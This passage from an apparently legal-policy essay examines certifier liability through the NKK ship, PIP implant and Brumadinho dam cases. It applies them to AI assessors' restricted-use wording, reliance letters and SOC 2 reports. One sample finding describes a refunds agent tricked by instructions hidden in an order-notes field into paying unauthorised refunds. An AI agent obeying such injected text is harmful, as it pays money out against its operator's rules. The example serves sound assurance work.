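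Lord Steyn, for the majority, relied mainly on how liability would affect everyone else. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides insured themselves on that basis. A claim against NKK would get round the cap, and shipowners would pay through higher fees. NKK was a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. If any survey could lead to a claim, he feared societies would become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. The cargo owners had not known that NKK was inspecting the ship.

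Lord Lloyd thought this was an ordinary case of physical damage. The surveyor knew the cargo was on board and would be lost if the ship sank. An architect who wrongly tells a builder that a wall can stay up is liable to the workman it falls on, and Lord Lloyd saw no reason to treat a surveyor differently.

Much of the majority's reasoning depends on arrangements specific to shipping. AI has no international agreement that caps what developers owe and no matching system of insurance for their victims. The worry about defensive inspection does apply to AI, particularly for a small non-profit assessor. But the case concerned cargo, and the English Court of Appeal declined to extend the decision to personal injury in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), holding that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to an injured passenger.

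### The PIP breast implants

The largest group of claims against a certifier comes from France and concerns silicone breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, a private organisation that a European government authorises to check medical devices before sale. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also certified the implant's design in 2004, and again in 2009 after the first certificate expired. In March 2010 French inspectors found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the approved file. PIP went into liquidation that month. Its managers, who had used the unapproved gel since October 2002, were later convicted of fraud. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed.

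A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice how much a notified body had to check. The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, however, the body must do whatever is necessary to find out. National law decides whether patients can then claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court a few months later because there was no proof that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

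The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, applied the same test to fuller evidence and ruled against TÜV Rheinland in a case with more than 8,500 opposing parties. A criminal investigation had found that PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, although PIP made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had said they checked the purchasing department, so the mismatch between purchases and production was a warning sign that called for a surprise visit.

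TÜV Rheinland replied that industry standards required only periodic audits and sampling, and that no auditor does the complicated work of matching gel orders to output without a reason to suspect fraud. It added that PIP's implants ruptured at about the same rate as other makers' until late 2009. These are serious points, since an auditor can't reconcile every ledger, but they are less persuasive because the auditors did find other problems. In a second judgment on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) noted that auditors from TÜV's French company, who had grown steadily closer to PIP, had recorded large, repeated departures from the approved procedures, played down their importance and recommended keeping the certificate.

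The French courts took ten years to get this far. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. Appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first appeal court to find against TÜV. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that a court in Versailles had taken the opposite view a month earlier.

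The 2023 judgments confirmed liability but sent back the question of when it began. One appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud started, and another only from September 2006, although the missing gel orders dated from 2004. The date matters because TÜV did not cause any harm that occurred before a careful audit would have exposed the fraud. Two further rulings followed in 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise them as meaning that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still gives those rulings as the French position.

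After the 2018 ruling, a lawyer for the victims told Le Quotidien du Médecin that 400,000 patients worldwide might claim compensation. At €15,000 each, those claims would total €6 billion.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. In September 2018, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD (a separate company from TÜV Rheinland) had issued a certificate of the dam's stability to Vale, the mine's operator.

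The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supports the victims, reports in *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026) that several other firms had refused to certify the dam before TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary did. By its account, internal emails suggest that the subsidiary's staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too, and criminal investigators concluded that the staff lowered the measuring standard until the dam passed. TÜV SÜD denies liability. It told Insurance Journal that it believed its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with local laws and standards (*TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany*, 2021).

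About 1,500 people are suing the German parent company, TÜV SÜD, in Munich for some €600 million. According to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, the Munich judges have to apply Brazilian law. The claimants argue that if TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had refused the certificate, the authorities and Vale would have restricted the mine and moved people out of the way. They do not say that they read the certificate themselves. Like the lift tenant's argument, theirs depends on proving what other people would have done.

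The trial resumed on 2 December 2026. Knauth (2026) reports in *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* that a Brazilian engineer testified that staff saw a German engineer as a kind of superior. This testimony bears on the main issue in the next stage, whether the parent company was responsible for what happened in Brazil. The technical experts had not delivered their reports by late November, according to the news agency KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*.

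A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February 2026, with hearings planned until May 2027. Munich prosecutors have investigated a German manager since 2019 but have not decided whether to charge him. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that their time to do so ends in January 2029. Nearly eight years after the dam collapse, no German court has decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay.

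### How certifiers word their reports

Certifiers have learned to describe their work narrowly. A claim under section 324A begins with what the certifier agreed to do, so a precise description of the work can keep a duty from arising. A disclaimer added at the end is weaker because it has to remove a duty that may already exist. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

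Assessors commonly limit their claims in four ways. An assessor can say it reviewed a document or a management system, as TÜV Rheinland did when it argued that its task was to audit PIP's procedures. It can say it examined samples, which is how the Californian judges understood Hearst's seal. It can add a date or a condition, as NKK's surveyor did by approving the *Nicholas H* only for her original voyage and asking for the welds to be examined again by May 1986. It can also avoid any general claim of safety, since Hearst's description of products as "good ones" was expensive to defend.

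An AI assessor who used all four might write:

> Between 3 and 14 November 2026 we ran 1,200 brain scans from two makes of scanner through version 4.1 of the model. We read the developer's description of its training data but did not check it. Our results do not apply to later versions or other scanners. We did not assess whether the model is safe for use with patients.

A date limit suits AI particularly well because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

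Careful wording doesn't always protect an assessor. TÜV Rheinland's formal role was narrow, but it was still liable for ignoring what its auditors could see. Narrow wording can also make a report useless. If the assessor in the example knew that most hospitals use a third make of scanner, the paragraph would be accurate but omit what a hospital most needs to know.

### An AI report before an injury or a cyberattack

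Suppose the assessor had been less careful. The developer pays for a report, and the assessor tests the model on only the two newest makes of scanner but writes that it reliably finds bleeding in the brain "on the scanners hospitals use". A hospital reads this and buys the model for its older scanners. The model misses a bleed, and a patient is left disabled.

The first four steps of section 324A look manageable for the patient. The assessor provided a service, anyone could see that it protected patients, the sentence claimed more than the tests supported, and a patient was hurt. At the fifth step, the patient could argue that the developer relied on the report when it decided to sell to hospitals with older equipment. The hospital's own reliance fits less neatly, because the hospital is neither the assessor's client nor the injured person. (If the hospital had commissioned the report, it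 would be the client.)

Section 311 of the Restatement, which the court quoted in *Hanberry*, fills that gap. It applies when an author carelessly gives someone false information and that person, reasonably acting on it, physically harms a third party whom the author should have expected to be in danger. The patient would still have to prove that an accurate sentence would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the hospital would have tested the model on its own scanners first.

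A cyberattack is a harder case. Suppose an assessor reports that a model will not help attack hospital computers, but carelessly failed to test a well-known way around its safeguards. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital. A patient dies while an ambulance looks for another hospital, and the hospital that was attacked spends $3 million restoring its systems. The patient's family can try to sue the assessor under section 324A. The $3 million is probably a purely financial loss, so the hospital faces the stricter rules for readers who lose money, and it may never have read the report. A court would also have to decide whether wiped data counts as damaged property.

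Both would face the argument that the criminals caused the harm. That argument is weaker than usual here, since the safeguards existed to stop such criminals. They would find it harder to answer evidence that the attackers could have used another model just as easily, or that the developer would have released this one regardless of the report's findings.

The implant judgments suggest a further risk for assessors with deep access. An outsider who tests a model through its public interface sees few warning signs. Someone working inside the developer might notice that the safety team reported 2,000 test runs but paid for only enough computing power to run 200, a discrepancy much like PIP's missing gel. Under the French approach, an assessor who could see it would have to follow it up. Better access makes a better report, but it also gives a claimant more warning signs to cite if the assessor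 missed something. No court is yet known to have decided such a claim against an AI assessor.

### Safe harbours and the missing defendant

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for good-faith AI safety research and auditing. They want the protection to depend on the auditor following established best practices, and to avoid "a liability gap".

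The proposal could cover a developer's promise not to sue researchers who break its terms of use while looking for flaws. Such a promise doesn't affect injured people's claims, because the developer gives up only its own. The proposal could also cover a law that stops an injured patient from suing a careless assessor, which would take away the patient's claim.

The case for the second kind is essentially Lord Steyn's. One serious claim could bankrupt a research non-profit, and an assessor that fears this may decline to examine the most dangerous models, or write reports so hedged that nobody can use them. Assessors would also have a strong reason to follow good practice if their protection depended on it.

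The objection is that the assessor may be the only defendant left. PIP was in liquidation within two weeks of the inspection that exposed it, so the women who wanted compensation turned to TÜV Rheinland. The owners of the cargo on the *Nicholas H* recovered less than a tenth of its value because the House of Lords protected the surveyor's employer. An AI start-up that causes a disaster could go into liquidation as quickly as PIP did.

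The condition about best practice only partly answers this. AI assessment has few settled practices, so a legislator would have to choose them early and might choose badly. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had followed the applicable industry standards, and a safe harbour based on those standards alone might have protected it. A better condition would also require assessors to follow up warning signs and withdraw protection from anyone who played them down.

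Someone also has to compensate the victims whom the safe harbour prevents from suing the assessor. Brundage and colleagues separately recommend that governments buying AI require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Extending that requirement to every developer whose assessor the safe harbour protects would give injured people a solvent source of compensation, provided the policy is large enough and still pays out if the developer becomes insolvent.

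## Writing the restricted-use paragraph

An assessor can limit its legal liability without legislation, through its contract and the restricted-use paragraph. These limits mainly affect claims by readers who lose money, and do little against claims by an injured patient. The paragraph is also meant to keep people from misreading a report they lack the background to understand.

### When the standards require one

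ISAE 3000 (Revised) lets the assessor choose whether to restrict the report to particular users. It does require every assurance report to have an addressee, meaning the party to whom the assessor directs it, and to warn readers when the criteria were designed for a special purpose.

US rules make the restriction compulsory in some cases. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard from the regulator that oversees audits of US public companies, lists four:

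- The criteria suit only a limited number of people, who either helped to set them or probably understand them well enough.
- Only particular people can see the criteria.
- The company responsible for the subject matter has not put its claim in writing.
- The report covers agreed-upon procedures.

In any of these cases, the accountant adds a separate paragraph at the end of the report. This paragraph must state that the report is solely for the "specified parties", identify them, and warn everyone else not to use the report.

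For most private companies, US accountants follow the standards of their professional body, the AICPA. CPA Academy, which trains accountants, explains that the AICPA's standard for examinations also calls for an alert when the criteria are restrictive, for example when they are available only to specified parties. RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* describes a proposed rewrite of that standard, which would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

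The rules differ on agreed-upon procedures. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Reporting to Third Parties* (2021) points out that the revised international standard lets the accountant decide whether to include the restriction, whereas the PCAOB requires it. None of these standards binds a research nonprofit unless it claims to follow them, but the reasons behind them apply to its reports too.

### Why specialised criteria call for a restriction

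The PCAOB says the need for a restriction depends on the report's purpose, its criteria, how well readers know the procedures, and the chance that someone will misunderstand the report out of context, but it does not list the risk of a lawsuit.

The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* gives an example in which an accountant checks a defence contractor's answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire and its instructions are suitable criteria, but they are not generally available to the public, so the accountant should normally restrict the use of the report.

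AI assessors often face the same problem. Suppose a developer and an assessor agree that a model's safeguards are adequate if five skilled testers, working for 20 hours each, cannot get useful answers to 30 questions about making a toxin. They keep the questions secret because publishing them would help an attacker. A reader who sees only "the safeguards met the agreed criteria" cannot tell whether the questions were hard or the testers had enough time. The assessor should therefore restrict the report's use, even if nobody could sue over it.

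If the assessor can publish the criteria and ordinary readers can follow them, the criteria are no reason to restrict the report's use. The assessor may still want a restriction because of the liability risk, but it should know which problem it is solving, since a liability cap doesn't make an obscure test easier to understand.

### Restricting use and restricting distribution

A restriction on use limits what readers may do with the report, and it belongs in the report, where any reader can see it. A restriction on distribution, which bars the client from sharing the report, needs to be in the contract because only someone who has agreed to keep the report private is obliged to do so.

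The PCAOB does not hold accountants responsible for controlling how a client distributes a restricted report. The AICPA's *Alert That Restricts the Use of the Auditor's Written Communication*, a standard for financial audits, adds that accountants cannot control distribution after release. They may, however, get the client to agree beforehand not to pass the report on.

When one document contains both restricted and public material, the PCAOB restricts the whole report, while the AICPA lets auditors restrict only the part that needs it, if headings clearly separate it from the rest. An AI assessor can avoid the question by issuing separate restricted and public reports. If the developer then binds the two together, the PCAOB still treats each as a separate report.

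### The choices in order

In the earlier example, the refunds agent's assessor charged $200,000 and capped its liability to the developer, here called Larkspur, at $400,000.

The assessor starts with the addressee, ordinarily the client. Chartered Accountants Ireland tells accountants not to issue a report if it is unclear whom they are providing it to. Adding a name as a courtesy is risky. Under Grant Thornton's *Terms and Conditions* (2020), the addressees are the client and anyone to whom the accounting firm has agreed to accept a duty of care. A retailer named after "To" could argue that the assessor likewise meant to accept a duty of care to it.

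The paragraph should state the report's purpose as a specific decision, such as "to help Larkspur's directors decide whether to release version 3.2". Using the report to value the company would then fall outside that purpose, even if Larkspur itself did it. A vague purpose such as "to inform stakeholders about safety" could cover a licence, an investment or a takeover. To be specific, the assessor has to know who wants the report, why, and what depends on it. Chartered Accountants Ireland advises finding this out early, because the client may already have promised a third party a form of report that no accountant could sign.

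The assessor should next name the permitted readers or describe a closed group, such as "Larkspur's directors". If someone asks to join later, the AICPA has the auditor obtain that party's written acknowledgement that it understands the work, the criteria and the report. If the report is already out, the auditor either amends it without changing the date or confirms the addition in a letter stating that it has done no further work since. Keeping the original date is useful for an AI report because a retailer that joins in March needs to know that the tests took place in November.

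The assessor then decides which readers may rely on the report and which may only read it. A retailer's own auditor might want to use it as evidence. ICAEW's *Assurance Reports on Internal Controls of Service Organisations* (2006) advises accountants to disclaim responsibility to customers' auditors, who have to judge for themselves how much the report proves.

A restriction on sharing the report needs some exceptions. Chartered Accountants Ireland's sample wording forbids the client from sharing the report with anyone without written permission. Taken literally, that would stop Larkspur from showing it to its lawyers without first getting permission. A client that has to break one part of a restriction early on will probably not take the rest seriously, so the assessor should allow disclosure to professional advisers and wherever the law requires it.

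The Irish sample also forbids the client to refer to the report in any other document, which would cover advertisements. A short quotation omits the definitions and limits around it, and a badge omits the report's entire text. The IAASB does not let an assessor report by a symbol unless a written report is readily available with it, such as through a link. A developer therefore cannot properly display an assessor's badge to the public if the public may not read the report.

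The expiry clause should give a date and name the changes that end the report, because Larkspur could change the agent the day after the report is issued. Even after the report expires, the IAASB's standard requires an assessor to respond appropriately if it learns of a fact that might have changed its report had it known in time, although it has no duty to look for such facts.

The liability cap comes last, and the contract or a signed letter also has to contain it. Chartered Accountants Ireland's sample sets a single cap on total liability to the client, the third party and everyone else. This is simple for the assessor but can leave the third party with nothing. In the earlier example, Larkspur lost $2 million and a retailer lost $6 million. If they shared a cap of $1.4 million, Larkspur could claim first and take all of it. Separate caps of $400,000 for Larkspur and $1 million for the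 retailer would prevent Larkspur's claim from reducing the amount available to the retailer.

### Reliance letters, release letters and click-through notices

ICAEW describes four ways for accountants to deal with a client's customers. They can sign one contract with the client and the customers together. They can let customers join the client's contract later and accept its terms, including the cap. They can require customers to sign away any claim before they see the report. Or they can contract with the client alone and put a disclaimer in the report. (The guidance dates from 2006, and ICAEW replaced it in 2020.)

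Chartered Accountants Ireland generally prefers a letter that the client, the third party and the accountant all sign. This suits a single large customer who helps to choose the tests. It becomes impractical with 300 customers, as ICAEW acknowledges, and a standard reliance letter that each customer can sign later is easier.

| Document | What the reader agrees to | What the reader gets | When to use it |
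|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance letter | The terms of the engagement, including a cap | A right to claim, up to the cap | A customer or insurer making the decision for which the assessor wrote the report |
| Release letter | That the assessor owes it nothing and it will bring no claim | A copy to read | A bank, a possible buyer of the developer, or a customer who is still comparing products |
| Click-through notice | Usually the same as a release letter, by ticking a box | A download | Many readers and low stakes |
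| Notice in the report | Nothing | Whatever copy reaches it | Unknown readers |

A click-through notice is an unsigned release letter. It should show the terms before the download, require a deliberate click, and record who clicked and when. It is weaker than a signed letter because the person clicking may be a junior employee with no authority to give up the company's claims. Grant Thornton's *AAF 01/20 is live* also warns that electronic distribution makes people more likely to use a report beyond its original purpose, and expects auditors to tighten the checks on who can open it.

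If potential customers will not sign anything, ICAEW's fallback is for the accountant to let the client share the report on condition that a written statement goes with every copy. The statement explains that the accountant did not do the work for potential customers and accepts no responsibility to them. The accountant can also ask the client for an indemnity, a promise to cover any third-party claim. An indemnity does not stop the claim, though, and it is worth nothing if the client has gone into liquidation, as PIP did.

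Some customers will send their own form. ICAEW's *Reporting to third parties* (2020) notes that accountants don't have to sign such forms. Chartered Accountants Ireland warns against forms that ask about a client's future solvency, since no amount of work could support an answer. A form asking an AI assessor to confirm that the agent "will not cause financial loss" has the same defect.

### A paragraph for the developer alone

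Suppose Larkspur at first wants the report only for its own decision about the release. The assessor could write:

> We prepared this report for Larkspur Ltd under our engagement letter of 2 November 2026, to help its directors decide whether to release version 3.2 of its refunds agent. Only Larkspur's directors and employees, and the lawyers advising them on that decision, may use the report, and only Larkspur may rely on it. Larkspur may not give the report to anyone else, or quote or mention it in an advertisement, a tender or an offering document, without our written consent. It may disclose the report if the law requires it to, and will tell us first if the law allows. Our conclusions apply to version 3.2 as we tested it between 9 and 20 November 2026. They lapse on 31 May 2027, or earlier if Larkspur changes the underlying model, the agent's instructions or the size of refund it can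 approve. The engagement letter limits our liability to Larkspur to $400,000. We accept no responsibility to anyone else for this report, except where the law does not let us exclude it.

Some of the wording needs explaining:

- "May use" and "may rely" are in separate sentences because the lawyers need to read the report but have no reason to claim on it.
- "Larkspur may not give the report to anyone else" repeats a promise in the engagement letter. Without that promise, Larkspur could say that it had never agreed to the restriction.
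- "An offering document" is there to keep the assessor clear of section 11 claims by investors in a public offering.
- "They lapse" has both a date and a list of changes. Six months is a judgement about how quickly this product changes, and a model that the developer updates weekly would need less.
- "Except where the law does not let us exclude it" stops the sentence from covering fraud, or personal injury in the UK. An English court may refuse to trim a clause that goes too far and strike out all of it.

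### A version for named customers

Three retailers then ask to see the report before they license the agent. The assessor agrees, and writes a new paragraph:

> We prepared this report for Larkspur Ltd and the three retailers listed in Appendix A, to help each retailer decide whether to license version 3.2 of Larkspur's refunds agent for up to one year. A retailer that has signed our reliance letter may rely on the report for that decision. The letter limits our liability to $1 million for all three retailers together. A retailer that has signed only our release letter may read the report but may not rely on it. Each retailer may show the report to its lawyers, auditors and insurers, to whom we accept no responsibility. Nobody may quote or mention it in advertising without our written consent. Our conclusions apply to version 3.2 with the settings in Appendix B. They lapse on 31 May 2027,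 or earlier if Larkspur changes the model, the agent's instructions or those settings. Larkspur has agreed to tell every listed retailer within five working days of such a change. We did not assess whether the agent suits any particular retailer's business.

The retailers can claim under this version, so the assessor should charge for it. This version adds the five-day notice because a retailer, unlike Larkspur's directors, might not know that the product had changed and might go on relying on a report that had already lapsed. The $1 million cap is "for all three retailers together", so one retailer with a large loss could use up all of it. A cautious retailer might therefore ask for a separate cap.

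### How the findings change

It would be a mistake to change the paragraph and leave the rest of the report alone. For Larkspur's directors, the main finding might read:

> The agent passed suite R4. Two of 600 injections got through, both via the order-notes field that your payments team flagged in October. With the approval limit on, we consider the remaining risk acceptable.

Larkspur's directors chose suite R4 with the assessor, know what the field is and set the limit themselves. The retailers know none of this. They also cannot tell to whom the risk is acceptable. For them, the assessor might write:

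> We sent the agent 600 messages designed to trick it into paying refunds that a shop's rules did not allow. A trick succeeded if the agent ordered a payment of any size. Two succeeded, both by hiding instructions in the box for order notes. Before the tests, we and Larkspur agreed that the agent would pass if no more than three tricks succeeded. A retailer may need a stricter standard. During the tests, a person had to approve any refund above $50. Retailers can switch this limit off, and we did not test the agent without it. All our messages were in English. Our result does not predict how often real fraudsters will succeed, since they can study the agent and keep trying.

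The second version is about three times as long. It defines a successful trick, replaces the name of the test suite with a description, and no longer assumes that the approval limit is on. It leaves out "acceptable" because the retailers have to decide that for themselves. Two successes in 600 is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt independently had that one-in-300 chance, a fraudster who sent 300 messages would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. The approval limit keeps that payment to at most $50 unless a person approves more, but without the limit it could be the price of a television.

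The limits should also appear next to the finding. Chartered Accountants Ireland tells accountants to put qualifications in the body of a report, and never only in the covering letter, so that nobody can detach them. The IAASB wants the summary of the work to be objective, without embellishment, and not so brief that it becomes ambiguous. ICAEW adds that work done for customers in general may miss a problem that matters greatly to one customer. For example, a retailer with many French-speaking customers would learn from the second version that nobody had tested the agent in French.

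### How the paragraph fails

The client's marketing is the most common threat to the restriction. Larkspur puts "independently proven 99.7% fraud-proof" on its website, and a shop buys the agent without seeing the report. The assessor may have a claim against Larkspur for breach of contract, but the shop never read the restriction. The assessor should object in writing at once and ask for a correction, because a court may later consider the assessor's conduct as well as the report's wording.

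A guidance article on CAalley, a site for Indian accountants, warns that an auditor's actions may override a disclaimer if they are inconsistent with it, citing the English case *Amathus Drinks v EAGK* (2023). This is a particular risk for assessors who help with sales. RPC's *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews* describes a subtler form of the problem. Auditors are receiving many requests, presented as routine, to look further ahead than usual when they assess whether a client can stay in business. Agreeing could increase the risk of owing a duty to a third party. An AI assessor that joins a sales call, or adds a test because a customer asked for it, is in a similar position. ICAEW advises accountants to end correspondence with third parties before it becomes protracted or undermines the disclaimer.

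A leak is different because the reader has usually made no promise. If the whole report leaks, it includes the restricted-use paragraph, and the new reader will struggle to show that the assessor wrote the report for them. A screenshot of the findings would omit the paragraph, so it helps to print a one-line version on every page. Neither version stops a criminal from copying the order-notes trick, so the exact messages that worked should be in a separate appendix that only the developer's engineers receive.

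A law may also require the report to be published, which ends the restriction on distribution but can leave the restriction on use in place. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3305*, the usual paragraph is appropriate for certain reports to a regulator even if the law may put them on the public record. Some regulators forbid the disclaimer itself. ACCA's *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports* notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept audit reports from foreign companies that contain the standard disclaimer wording British auditors adopted after the *Bannerman* case.

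Finally, a court may find the disclaimer unreasonable. The leading English case is the House of Lords' 1989 decision in *Smith v Eric S Bush*. Mrs Smith wanted to buy a modest house with a loan from a building society. The society hired the surveyors Eric S Bush to value it, and Mrs Smith paid the fee and received a copy of their report with a disclaimer of responsibility. The report mentioned no essential repairs. The surveyor had failed to check the chimney's support, part of which an earlier owner had removed, and about 18 months later the chimney fell through the roof.

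The judges rejected the surveyors' argument that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 did not apply because their disclaimer had prevented any duty from arising. Under the Act, a business that excludes liability for financial loss or property damage caused by its negligence has to show that the exclusion is reasonable, even if it words the exclusion as a denial of duty. Lord Griffiths asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practically have obtained her own advice, how difficult the task was, and who could best bear the loss or insure against it. Mrs Smith won on these points because buyers of modest houses could rarely afford a second survey and the inspection was simple. Lord Griffiths left open whether the answer would be the same for large commercial property.

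Applied to Larkspur's retailers, these questions point in different directions. A national chain can negotiate and insure itself. A shop with three employees is much closer to Mrs Smith, and neither can commission its own tests of the agent's internal workings unless Larkspur allows it. On the other hand, testing an AI agent is harder than looking for a missing chimney support, and assessors may not be able to buy enough insurance. A court would probably uphold the disclaimer against the chain, but the small shop might defeat it. A cap is easier to defend than a complete exclusion, because the Act specifically directs courts to consider the author's resources and the insurance it could have bought. (For consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has since replaced this test with one of fairness.)

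In the US, a clear warning not to rely on a report makes it hard for a reader to show justified reliance under section 552.

### Selling credibility without standing behind it

An assessor who includes a restrictive paragraph appears to profit from customers' trust without accepting responsibility to them. Larkspur pays for the report because the assessor's name will reassure customers, but the assessor then tells those customers not to rely on the report.

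Some accountants make this objection themselves. In 2003 ACCA, a professional body for accountants, decided not to encourage standard disclaimers in audit reports. It thought they could devalue the report and would not help auditors regain public confidence after several large failures. It argued that an auditor's best protection is to do the work properly, and that nobody should use a blanket disclaimer to avoid a contentious issue that belongs in the opinion. When ACCA consulted its insurance brokers, they expected the new wording to have no direct effect on the price of cover. That weakens the argument that disclaimers keep audits affordable, although the brokers considered only one change of wording, not the removal of every limit.

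The large firms took the other side. Accountancy Age's *Big Four limit audit liability* reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers added a disclaimer before ICAEW had issued any guidance, and the other three followed. ICAEW described the wording as a clarification that would reduce the scope for auditors to take on responsibilities to third parties. On this view the auditor is still responsible for the report, but only to the people who hired it or whom it agreed to protect. Chartered Accountants Ireland adds that accountants are not insurers, and that a third party that wants a guarantee should get one from a bank or buy its own insurance.

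The reply is persuasive when applied to strangers, because an assessor that earned $200,000 cannot sensibly guarantee the purchases of every shop that comes across its report. It is much weaker when applied to the customers the developer hired the assessor to reassure. If the assessor lets Larkspur advertise the result, it should offer those customers a reliance letter with a liability cap large enough to matter. If it won't accept any responsibility to them, it should not let Larkspur use its name in sales material.

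## How SOC 2 divides a detailed report from a public one

A developer can reassure the public without giving attackers its test results by commissioning two reports from the same assessment. Accountants have sold reports in this form since 2011. The detailed report, SOC 2, goes to customers and certain other groups, while anyone may read the short one, SOC 3.

Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) describes the demand behind these reports. Companies were handing data and tasks to outside providers, such as cloud hosts and payroll processors, and wanted evidence that the providers had good controls. (A control is a routine that prevents or catches a problem, such as closing an employee's accounts on their last day.) Existing reports covered only controls that affected a customer's financial statements, so the AICPA created SOC 2 to cover security,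 availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which roughly means that a system processes data completely and correctly. The provider's managers choose which of the five the auditor examines, so two companies' SOC 2 reports may have little in common.

### The parts of the report

| Section | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opinion, with its scope, its limits and the restriction on use | The auditor |
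| 2 | Management's assertion, a signed claim that the description is accurate and the controls are sound | The company |
| 3 | The system description, covering services, software, staff, data and procedures | The company |
| 4 | The controls and, in a Type 2 report, the tests of each one and the results | The company lists the controls; the auditor writes the tests and results |
| 5 | Other information, such as replies to the findings (optional) | The company |

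For METR's own *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), the accounting firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which METR runs its tests. AI developers have a reason to read the report because METR's confidential data includes the existence and performance of unreleased models. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's description of the platform met the AICPA's criteria and that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025.

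A Type 1 report like this one covers the design of the controls on a single date. For example, METR wrote in its description that it reviews users' access every quarter. The auditor judged whether METR's controls were well designed, but gave no opinion on whether METR had carried them out. A Type 2 report covers a period of months and adds that opinion and the tests behind it. In QuesTek's *2026 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2026), about a materials company's digital platform, the controls and tests fill about 80 of roughly 110 pages.

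### Who may use the details

Insight Assurance, METR's auditor, restricted its report to METR's management, the platform's users, METR's business partners, the professionals who advise them, prospective users and partners, and regulators. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that readers outside the company should also understand the system, how it connects to their own, the risks it faces and how the controls address those risks. Insight Assurance also expects them to understand the limits of internal controls.

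Readers without this background may misunderstand the results. For example, someone who does not know that auditors test samples could take "no exceptions noted" as proof that the company always followed its procedures. Someone else could mistake one late form for evidence of a break-in.

Unlike the paragraph that listed three retailers in an appendix, this one describes whole groups, and "prospective users" could include almost any company that is thinking of buying. Some companies go further and put the report online. METR and OneTrust (2025), a privacy software company, both publish their reports on their websites, although the cover of OneTrust's report calls it confidential and distinguishes a "specified user" from a "non-specified user". Members of the public can therefore read either report even if the auditor did not write it for them.

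### Three missing access reviews

Suppose Larkspur, the developer of the refunds agent, commissions a Type 2 report for the year to 30 September 2026. It has 30 systems that hold customers' data. Every quarter, the manager of each system is supposed to check who can log in and remove anyone who no longer needs access, which makes 120 reviews a year. The auditor picks 25 of them at random and finds no record of three. Section 4 would contain a row like this:

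| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter, system managers review who has access and remove anyone who no longer needs it. | We inspected the records of 25 of the 120 reviews due in the period. | Exception noted. Larkspur had no record of 3 of the 25 reviews. |

An exception is a case in which a control did not work as described. Three in 25 is 12%, which would mean about 14 missing reviews over the year. But the sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

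Larkspur's managers can reply in Section 5. KPMG (2024) advises managers in this position to find out how widespread the failure was, whether other controls worked in the meantime, and whether any harm resulted. Larkspur might write:

> All three reviews were due in June, after the manager responsible had left. We have since checked the other 117 and found none missing. When we did the three late reviews, we found that one former contractor still had an account. Our logs show that nobody used it after the contractor left. Every system now has a deputy manager.

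The reply covers all of KPMG's points except other controls, but a careful reader would doubt its second sentence. If only three of the 120 reviews were missing, a random sample of 25 would include all three less than 1% of the time, so Larkspur may well have overlooked others. The auditor ordinarily gives no opinion on Section 5, so a customer who cares how many reviews are missing should ask Larkspur for the records.

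The auditor's opinion may still be unqualified, meaning it has no reservations, because it concerns whether the controls together gave reasonable assurance that Larkspur kept its security commitments. Perhaps people can reach these systems only from a laptop issued by Larkspur, and the auditor found no exceptions when testing that control. The contractor had returned the laptop, so the forgotten account was of little use. According to Bastion, a compliance company, a few isolated exceptions usually leave the opinion unqualified, while a pattern of failures may lead the auditor to qualify it. The auditor would find it much harder to give an unqualified opinion if the contractor had logged in and copied customers' data.

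### What readers of the SOC 3 miss

The accounting firm GBQ's guide *What is the SOC 3 Report?* explains that a SOC 3 omits the specific controls, the tests and the results, and shortens the system description. Larkspur's managers would assert in a SOC 3 that their controls were effective, and the auditor would agree. Both statements could be fair, but the reader would learn nothing about the missing reviews, the contractor's account or the doubtful reply.

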